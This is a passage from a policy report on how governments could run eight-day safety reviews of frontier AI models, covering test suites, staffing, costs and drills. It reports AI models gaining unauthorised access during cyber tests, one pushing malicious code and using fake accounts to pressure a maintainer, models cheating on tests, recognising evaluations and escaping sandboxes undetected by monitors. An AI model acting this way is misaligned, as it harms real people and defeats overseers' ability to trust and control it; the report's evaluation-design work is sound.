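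That dose was Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus. The surface protein it targets is only about 65 per cent identical in the Zaire and Bundibugyo viruses, so researchers could not assume that Ervebo would protect anyone against Bundibugyo. A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus joined the trial on 30 November, day 199. By then the Congolese authorities had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The new vaccine did benefit from older work, since it uses the same technology as the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. But Ervebo existed throughout, so the lack of a purpose-built vaccine cannot explain the whole delay, and it is unclear how much of the delay was spent on review.

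Bundibugyo is an unusually visible failure because the epidemic is so large. Most preparations that are never used leave little trace, because researchers write papers about the trial that started in four days and seldom about vaccine stored for an outbreak that never came. Of the four mock-up flu vaccines that the EU had authorised before the 2009 pandemic, three became pandemic vaccines, and the fourth is rarely mentioned. In 2022, Uganda also received or expected doses of two experimental vaccines other than the one it tested in 2025.

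This makes preparation look more reliable than it is. If a government prepares for ten emergencies and only one happens, a single success looks like a perfect record, even though the government paid to stay ready for all ten. Preparing for the other nine may still have been sensible insurance, but an evaluation should include its cost.

Britain comes closest to a fair count of how many prepared studies were used, because its researchers published a list of their sleeping studies in 2019, before anyone knew which would be useful. Seven of the eight studies on that list were activated. The ISARIC protocol appears only in the 2020 list of nine, so the count depends on which list is used. An AI testing body could publish the names and purposes of its prepared test suites each year, then report after an emergency which ones its reviewers had been able to use. This would allow a similar check without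 revealing any test questions.

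## Prepared evaluation suites and what they can miss

A prepared evaluation suite includes more than test questions. If reviewers still have to write, repair or negotiate anything during the eight-day review of the network-defence model, they lose time from the four days meant for expert testing.

### What has to be on the shelf

The largest item to prepare is a set of tests for each hazard that reviewers expect, such as attacks on computer networks, help with biological weapons, or sabotage by the model itself. Each set needs a public part, so that outsiders can judge whether the tests are sensible, and a secret part on which reviewers base their verdict. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then measures the model on a larger test set. Otherwise testers could spend a day fitting their setup to the tasks that produce the score.

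The software has to accept a new model within hours. AISI's Inspect is a free toolkit that keeps the tasks and scoring separate from the connection to the model, so testers can swap models without rewriting the tests. In June 2026 AISI announced that it was also open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations.

An evaluation can run slowly even with good software. METR gives a model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in total, which in theory take about a day. In practice the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated. The eight-day plan allows one day for automated runs, which is realistic only if somebody has already found most of these faults by running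 the suite on public models.

The test environment must also be secure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Reviewers reuse a prepared suite, so a mistake like this can affect one model after another until someone notices.

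Reviewers also need baselines. A new model's score of 70 per cent on a set of tasks means little until reviewers know how earlier models and human experts did on the same tasks. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it has plenty of results to compare with. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon as lacking standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks. It proposes a central Pentagon repository of benchmarks, which would let officials follow a model from one version to the next.

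Reviewers have to fix the pass marks before they see any results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over its second biology threshold. In one exercise, experts worked on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether an estimate of 20 days would have put it over.

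For conduct tests, the pass mark must include the number of clean runs required. By the formula used earlier for the narcolepsy trials, a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks has a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 300. A clean record over 300 tasks therefore supports a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 clean runs. METR (2026) also says that about 300 tasks are needed in each band of task length to measure whether a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time. It adds that the tasks must be highly diverse, because similar tasks may all miss the situation in which the model would fail.

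Thorough cyber tests need large token budgets, so computing power has to be reserved under contract. Some of it must be in classified facilities if the tests are secret, as the federal cyber benchmarks are, or if the tests use details of the government's own networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money.

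The last item is a template for the written safety argument that states the claims and leaves gaps for the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) could serve as a pattern. Its argument about misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. This structure lets a reviewer with one day for analysis quickly see which claim a new result undermines. However, hurried staff may fill in the gaps without asking whether the old claims fit the new model.

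### Testing by difference

If an earlier version of the model had a full review, a fast review can concentrate on what has changed since. Reviewers list the changes in training, tools, safeguards and intended use, then rerun the quick automated tests and compare the two versions' scores. Where they find no concern in either the list or the scores, they keep the earlier conclusion, and the experts spend their time on the rest.

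Developers already work this way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it compared the model's biological abilities with those of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold. For the risk of catastrophic misalignment, Anthropic referred readers to its August risk report.

Outside evaluators take similar shortcuts. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire, an interview and the trend of earlier models. It also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own, as it did for Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send prompts and read answers, but after a step change in capabilities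 they should be able to examine the model's internals and train it further.

The comparison can detect only differences larger than the noise. Suppose each version attempts 100 tasks once and solves about half. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

A real change of less than about 14 percentage points could then easily pass for chance. Reviewers with 400 tasks could halve that to 7 points. They should also compare the new model with the last version that had a full review, not just with the previous release. Five updates that each add 4 points could each look harmless but together add 20. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic's biology assessments. Each model is modestly better than the last, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a step change in advance.

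Tests that take little effort are worth repeating even for hazards that changes to a model were not meant to affect. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled the subject of biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

Testing only what changed from the old version fails when the new one is much more capable, because many reassuring conclusions depend on the old version being unable to do something. Such a jump can come within weeks of a full review. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 23 September METR (2026) had tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

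Earlier evaluation results may no longer apply when a model is given new tools or a new use, even if the model itself stays the same. An assistant that answers programmers' questions and an agent with administrator's rights on a hospital network may use the same weights. A review of the assistant would provide little evidence of what the agent does when it finds a password it was not supposed to use.

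The earlier review may also have been wrong. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent disclosures about cyber tests had made the company less certain. Anyone who had reused the old rating for another model would have had to correct that model's rating too. Reviewers can make such corrections easier by recording which earlier finding each conclusion depends on.

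The network-defence model is a poor candidate for testing by difference because it is far better than any released model at its intended work and would have unusual privileges on networks under attack. Reviewers could still reuse earlier work on its filters and access controls. They could also reuse work on hazards that have little to do with its new abilities, if the quick tests showed no change.

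### Tests that the best models have outgrown

In June 2026, METR tried the kind of quick check that prepared suites are meant for. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not set the limit. To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to run.

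In March, METR had already come close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. It estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR then warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it introduced an updated task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

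Longer tasks are slow to prepare because human experts have to do them first to establish how long they take. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, models could complete every task in a suite within a year, even if the hardest are eight times too long for today's best model. AI can't yet take over the design of new tests either. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

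When a model is too capable in some area for the tests to measure, reviewers can assume it is dangerous there and base their decision on its safeguards and conduct, rather than on what it is unable to do. Reviewers of the network-defence model would have to do this anyway.

Evaluators can also combine weak evidence from several sources, as METR did with Mythos 5. It considered the test results, the trend of earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information. This is a reasonable way to reach an opinion, but it doesn't give a hurried official a score to compare with a pass mark.

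### Tasks that leak

If developers train a model on text that includes a test task, the model can seem more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the task measures. If it has seen the answers to a capability test, it will look too dangerous, and reviewers may hold back something useful. The more worrying error occurs in conduct tests, where a model that has learned what the testers hope to see looks safer than it is.

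Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing scores on public and private tasks, but a large gap can appear without a leak. About 15 per cent of the tasks in the suite that METR (2026) analysed in March were public. Most models did about equally well when METR left these tasks out, but the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent. The cause was the model's high scores on one public set of AI research tasks, and METR thought those scores were legitimate.

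Each use of a secret task also risks exposing it, because testers have to send it to a computer that runs the model. METR runs its private tasks on open models only through providers that retain no data. A government testing body could go further by holding some tasks in reserve and sending them to a developer's system only in an emergency. Testers could try these tasks in advance only on models they can run on their own machines, so they would lack baselines for the strongest models unless developers agreed to install copies there.

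### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

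A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show how far the results are distorted. Anthropic came closer to measuring the distortion with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of this awareness on the model's behaviour.

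A clean result is weaker evidence of safety the more often bad models recognise a test and behave well during it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model would betray its operator, and that the conduct tests expose 60 per cent of such models and never flag a good one. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If awareness of being tested lets most bad models behave well, so that the tests expose only 10 per cent of them, a clean result after the same number of days of review lowers the chance only to about 4.5 per cent.

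Bad results deserve more weight than good ones, as an incident in AISI's tests illustrates. In July 2026 AISI (2026) discovered that, during a cyber evaluation, Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

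This advice prevents evaluators from explaining away a bad result, but it doesn't make a good one more reassuring. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. A team with eight days probably won't settle this question for a new model if the two organisations that studied the incident most closely can't settle it in three months.

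A more direct experiment would compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested and when it doesn't, for instance by weakening the internal signals associated with that belief. Reviewers would need access to the model's internals, so the access agreement should grant it in advance. They would also need practice with the technique, because weakening one signal may change the model in other ways.

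Officials also have less reason than before to expect monitoring during use to catch what the tests miss. AISI told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 per cent of the rounds, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all rounds. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

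Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss steps the model doesn't write down. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

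### Hazards that nobody listed

The AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project was meant to measure how well the model could retrieve a protected piece of data, known as a flag, from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A program that checked only whether the model had found the flag would have scored all 43 runs without detecting any of these nine cases. By the time AISI identified the problem in July, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

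Anthropic took even longer to find one of the four incidents in its own tests. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in July and found three, but the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

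Reviewers can reduce this blind spot by keeping complete logs and preparing software to search them for anything unusual, as well as for the answers to the test. AISI built a monitor of this kind for cheating and treats its counts as a lower limit, since the monitor may miss cases. In one cyber evaluation, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, so ordinary network security may detect behavior that the scoring software was not designed to record.

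Experts should also have some hours to test the system without a script. They may not find an unlisted hazard in that time, so the reviewers should report how long they looked and where.

### Abilities and aims

Capability tests are easy to automate because software can often check the result, for example by running a repaired program's tests. Models sometimes cheat, so people still have to review suspicious runs, but they know what a legitimate success would look like.

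Evaluators have no such answer to check when they test a model's aims. Suppose an agent finds a password that would let it exceed its orders and doesn't use it. It may be respecting its limits, but it may also have failed to see what the password was for or guessed that someone had planted it. Software can count how often each type of agent leaves the password alone, but somebody has to judge why, and how the agent would act when the stakes are higher. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and expressly does not assess its alignment.

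Anthropic's risk report shows how much an argument about a model's aims depends on judgement. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. A fast review could repeat parts of the assessment with prepared tests, but for the other three grounds it would have to rely on the developer's account or on work done before the emergency. The report lists sudden changes with scale and unrecognised evaluation awareness among the limits of the argument, and both would be real concerns for a model with a large jump in ability.

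### What eight days could certify

A well-stocked suite would give the network-defence model's reviewers results like those in this table if the tests went well. The figure of 300 jobs is illustrative.

| Question | What reviewers could certify after 8 days | What they would have to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and repair flaws? | Its success rate on secret tasks with a stated token budget, compared with earlier models and human experts | The upper limit of its abilities, and how well its repairs work on old government software that the tests don't include |
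| Can outsiders misuse it? | Known jailbreaks fail, and experts found no new universal one in the time they had | Whether more days of attack would succeed |
| Can intruders turn it against its operator? | It ignores a fixed set of hostile instructions hidden in files and logs | Instructions that attackers invent after the release |
| Does it stay within its orders? | No violations in 300 varied simulated jobs | Whether it behaves the same way on a real network |
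| Can operators catch and stop it? | The off switch works, and monitors catch a measured share of planted sabotage | Sabotage subtler than the planted examples |
| Does it have hidden aims? | The tests found no sign of any | Whether it has any |

The first row is the most solid, but it mainly shows the minister that the model is useful. The fourth row would probably worry a careful reader most. Finding no violations in 300 jobs is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1 in 100. If the model rewrites software on a thousand servers, it could do something unauthorised on about ten of them. Enough computing power would make it possible to do the 3,000 runs needed to lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, but somebody would have to write thousands of sufficiently different jobs before the emergency.

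The certificate should also name the exact model version, its tools and permissions, the active safeguards, and the use the reviewers tested it for. Permissions are especially important because they determine how much depends on the open questions. Engineers have a chance to catch a bad repair if the model only proposes repairs and they test each one before installing it. But if the model installs repairs by itself overnight, the government is relying on its conduct on a real network, which the reviewers could not certify.

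## Standing review teams and reserves of experts

A government can't add people who know how to use a test suite as quickly as it can copy the suite, which takes minutes. The expert testing in an eight-day review begins on time only if enough experts are already on the payroll, hold clearances and know the developer's systems.

### Why people take longer to prepare than tests

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI specialists during a crisis. It finds that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. The government in the hypothetical case has 10 working days, and three months is about 65.

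Many AI experts in America cannot get the security clearances that a crisis would often require because they are not citizens, and the rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others. Those who remain often hold shares or options in AI companies. Selling these for a few weeks' service is unattractive, and restrictions after they leave may limit which jobs they can take next. The government also pays much less than the companies, and its hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates quickly.

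Experts also need to know how a particular developer's systems work, which usually requires access that developers are reluctant to give. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation. They include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the work ends.

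Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A team assembled during a wave of cyberattacks would have to reach a similar standard of security within days.

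### AISI and CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The two ratios imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, though this is not an official figure.

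Neither body can forbid a release, but AISI seems to have more informal influence. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A British minister who wanted a model quickly would probably hear from AISI before deciding.

AISI also has a stronger public record than CAISI. Transformer points out that the developers' published documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's work, since it no longer publishes its assessments. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI.

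A small team loses more with each departure. CAISI's director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials were about to leave for the White House.

Congress could give the centre legal status and more money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, recommended making CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risks and funding it accordingly. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the ceiling that House appropriators had set, while a broader draft would authorise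 $100 million. Legal status might matter as much as the extra money, because good evaluators are easier to recruit for an office that the next administration can't simply close.

### Hiring routes and a reserve corps

O’Brien and colleagues identified three existing hiring routes as the most promising, but each has a gap that would hinder a release review:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost with their employers, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
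- Appointments as an expert or consultant are open to people from companies, but appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. Testing models is what CAISI's employees do, so this rule could keep a consultant out of the very job the government needs done.
- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal federal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost of a salary.

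Their most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits beforehand, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Agencies would first list the AI experts they already employ and their clearances. They would also sign contracts in advance, some keeping experts on retainer for immediate activation. The proposals also include more clearance investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and having each agency recognize clearances granted by others, as well as a new hiring authority for AI security experts and better-qualified recruiters.

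Part of the paper's case for a reserve is that keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff at competitive salaries would cost too much and probably break federal pay ceilings. This is a good argument for a general AI crisis force but a weaker one for release reviews, which need only dozens of people and can keep them busy between emergencies.

Some reservists would also have conflicts of interest or be needed elsewhere. Suppose 24 of 40 reservists work for the three leading developers. All 24 would have a conflict, whether they work for the company whose model is under review or for one of its rivals, which leaves 16. The security specialists best able to review a network-defence model are also the people every hospital and port under attack would be trying to hire that week. The authors expect employers to resist lending staff in a crisis for the same reason.

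### Planning for functions instead of scenarios

A reserve also needs a list of skills to recruit, which depends on the emergencies planners have in mind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue against picking a few likely crises and preparing for each, because experts disagree too much about AI to rank crises reliably. They propose listing what a state must be able to do instead, with each capability defined as a function applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Planners then ask how many different crises each capability would help with.

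The method has three steps. Planners first build a library of scenarios in four classes: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For each capability in each scenario, raters then ask whether it applies, whether the government could deploy it in time and whether anything else could replace it, and they score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious damage, while a stricter rule counts only those in which it decides the outcome.

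The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the project's own team did the rating, so its rankings are illustrative. Getting institutions to act together ranked near the top under most ranking rules, but it decided the outcome in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. Coordination may rank high partly because it is defined so broadly that it helps a little in almost every scenario. In the large majority of cases, the raters thought the government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first.

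Under this approach, a standing team for release reviews would practise the tasks common to every emergency, such as connecting an unfamiliar model to test software, attacking its safeguards and writing a verdict within days. The reserve can supply specialists such as biologists or power-grid engineers.

Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain's pandemic planning as a warning because it focused on influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. But most of Britain's sleeping studies had also been planned for influenza, and researchers could still use nearly all of them against COVID-19. Preparing for a single scenario seems to do less harm if someone later asks what else the preparation could be used for.

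### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some outside reviewers now work in AI developers' offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot hold shares in the company they assess.

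OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). The terms vary considerably. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and the OpenAI terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

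| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Its conclusions, without a veto by Anthropic | Publication of some sensitive details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, but nothing learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it formally | Confidential details, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
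| METR at OpenAI | Training snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, possibly after a delay | Confidential details, and access beyond that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only | More access, particular staff members and non-public details |
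| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | What it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential details |

None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a release. Sam Altman promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

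Even limited embedding would save time in an emergency. In the example, access and security terms take five of the 25 days, and an evaluator who already has a desk, a company laptop and a signed agreement would skip most of them. Embedding would also shorten the five days for connecting test software, since Transluce, for example, may use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models.

Embedded staff can also start testing earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some dangers, because a model may already have done harm while the developer was using it internally. A team that has followed a model through training knows where to look for problems in the finished version. It still has to test that version for its new use, analyse the results and give somebody a verdict.

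The present agreements would make the last of these awkward. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its published terms give ministers no way to ask for its opinion of an unreleased model. An emergency clause could fix this by allowing evaluators to share their findings immediately and confidentially with a named government body. Without one, the people best placed to warn the government might need the developer's permission first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to repair flaws before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for publication, but a confidential warning shouldn't have to wait for the repair.

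Deep access doesn't make reviews quick either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR spent some of the 113 days writing the review and agreeing redactions. Even so, a finding like this is more likely to come from months of embedded work before an emergency than from eight days during one.

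The OpenAI arrangements are also temporary. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a team of six from Apollo will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. For emergencies, continuity matters more than the reports, because a crisis could happen after a temporary team has left.

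### A yearly cost for two reviews at once

This estimate of what a government would have to spend to run two expedited reviews at the same time assumes 12 people per review. It starts from the embedded teams of six, but each of those teams has a fairly narrow question. An expedited review has to cover capabilities, safeguards and conduct together, so 12 is a plausible minimum. The other figures below are also assumptions.

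| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 reviewers, 6 more to cover leave and training, and 6 for security, legal work and administration, at $350,000 each including overheads | $12.6m |
| Computing power | 12 reviews a year, routine or urgent, at $500,000 each | $6.0m |
| New tests | 5 sets of long tasks, each needing 3,200 hours of expert work at $150 an hour | $2.4m |
| Secure offices and computers | Fixed sum | $3.0m |
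| Reserve | 40 outside experts at $25,000 each for retainers and training | $1.0m |
| **Total** | | **$25.0m** |

This total is two and a half times CAISI's regular budget and about 30 per cent of what AISI seems to have. Pay is the most uncertain item. If the government had to offer twice as much per person to compete with developers, the total would rise to $37.6 million. The allowance for computing power assumes that developers pay for the heaviest work. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour, nearly three times the allowance for a whole review.

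Under the invented figures used earlier, an 8-day review is worth $110 million more than a waiver, after subtracting the cost of delay. A team costing $25 million a year would therefore pay for itself if it replaced one waiver every 4.4 years, even if it did nothing useful in between.

### Keeping the team busy

A team with nothing to do between emergencies is easy to cut, and the fall in pandemic research funding after COVID-19 suggests that cuts can come quickly. The obvious solution is to have the same people review ordinary releases all year. They would get to know each developer's systems and have work to show a finance ministry every month.

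The record of the two institutes only partly supports this reply. CAISI tests models year-round but gets only $10 million in regular funding. AISI does similar work, publishes much more of it and has about eight times as much funding. Legislators will find it hard to defend work they never see, although two cases can't establish that publishing protects a budget, and the two governments differ in many other ways.

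Routine work also takes up capacity that an emergency would need. Suppose the two teams share the 12 yearly reviews equally and each review takes 20 working days. Each team is busy for 120 of about 220 working days, or 55 per cent. If their schedules are independent, both are busy on 30 per cent of days, and at least one is busy on 79 per cent. A government that suddenly needed two expedited reviews would therefore have to interrupt at least one routine review about four times out of five.

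The developer whose review stops halfway could wait, but under voluntary rules it could also release its model without the missing tests. The emergency would then have caused a waiver for an unrelated model. Reservists could take over the interrupted review. It would usually be less urgent and less secret than the emergency review, so some of them might not need a clearance.

Filling part of the calendar with work that can wait would also help. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment was not tied to any model's release, so an evaluator could put similar work aside on the first day of an emergency without delaying a launch.

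## Drills and what they reveal

A government can use drills to find out before an emergency whether its reviewers could drop their routine work and reach a sound verdict in eight days. A drill is a rehearsal of an expedited review with the results recorded. The simplest drills show whether people know whom to call. A drill must be much more demanding to show whether the reviewers would notice a dangerous flaw.

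### From a conference table to a live model

In a discussion exercise (or tabletop exercise), officials talk through an invented emergency for a few hours. Suppose a minister wants the network-defence model in 10 days. The participants have to say who can open the developer's systems on a Saturday, who has the authority to refuse the release, and what happens if the tests are unfinished on day 10. The exercise can reveal, before a real emergency, that two officials each believe the other one decides. But nobody uses a model, so the participants can assume that the software works without checking it.

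In a partial rehearsal, the reviewers use their real accounts to run their test software on a model that is already public. The eight-day plan allows one day for setting up both access and software, and a rehearsal would show whether that is realistic. Reviewers tend to discover expired passwords, lapsed clearances and fully booked computers only when they try to start. The verdict matters little because the reviewers already know roughly what the model can do.

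An unannounced live run covers the whole review, using a model the reviewers have not seen. The organisers plant flaws in the model beforehand and keep the list secret. Only this kind of drill can measure d, the chance that a review finds a serious flaw.

| Drill | Contacts and authority | Access and software | Quality of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Tested | Assumed to work | Not tested |
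| Partial rehearsal | Tested only if the deciding officials join in | Tested | Barely tested |
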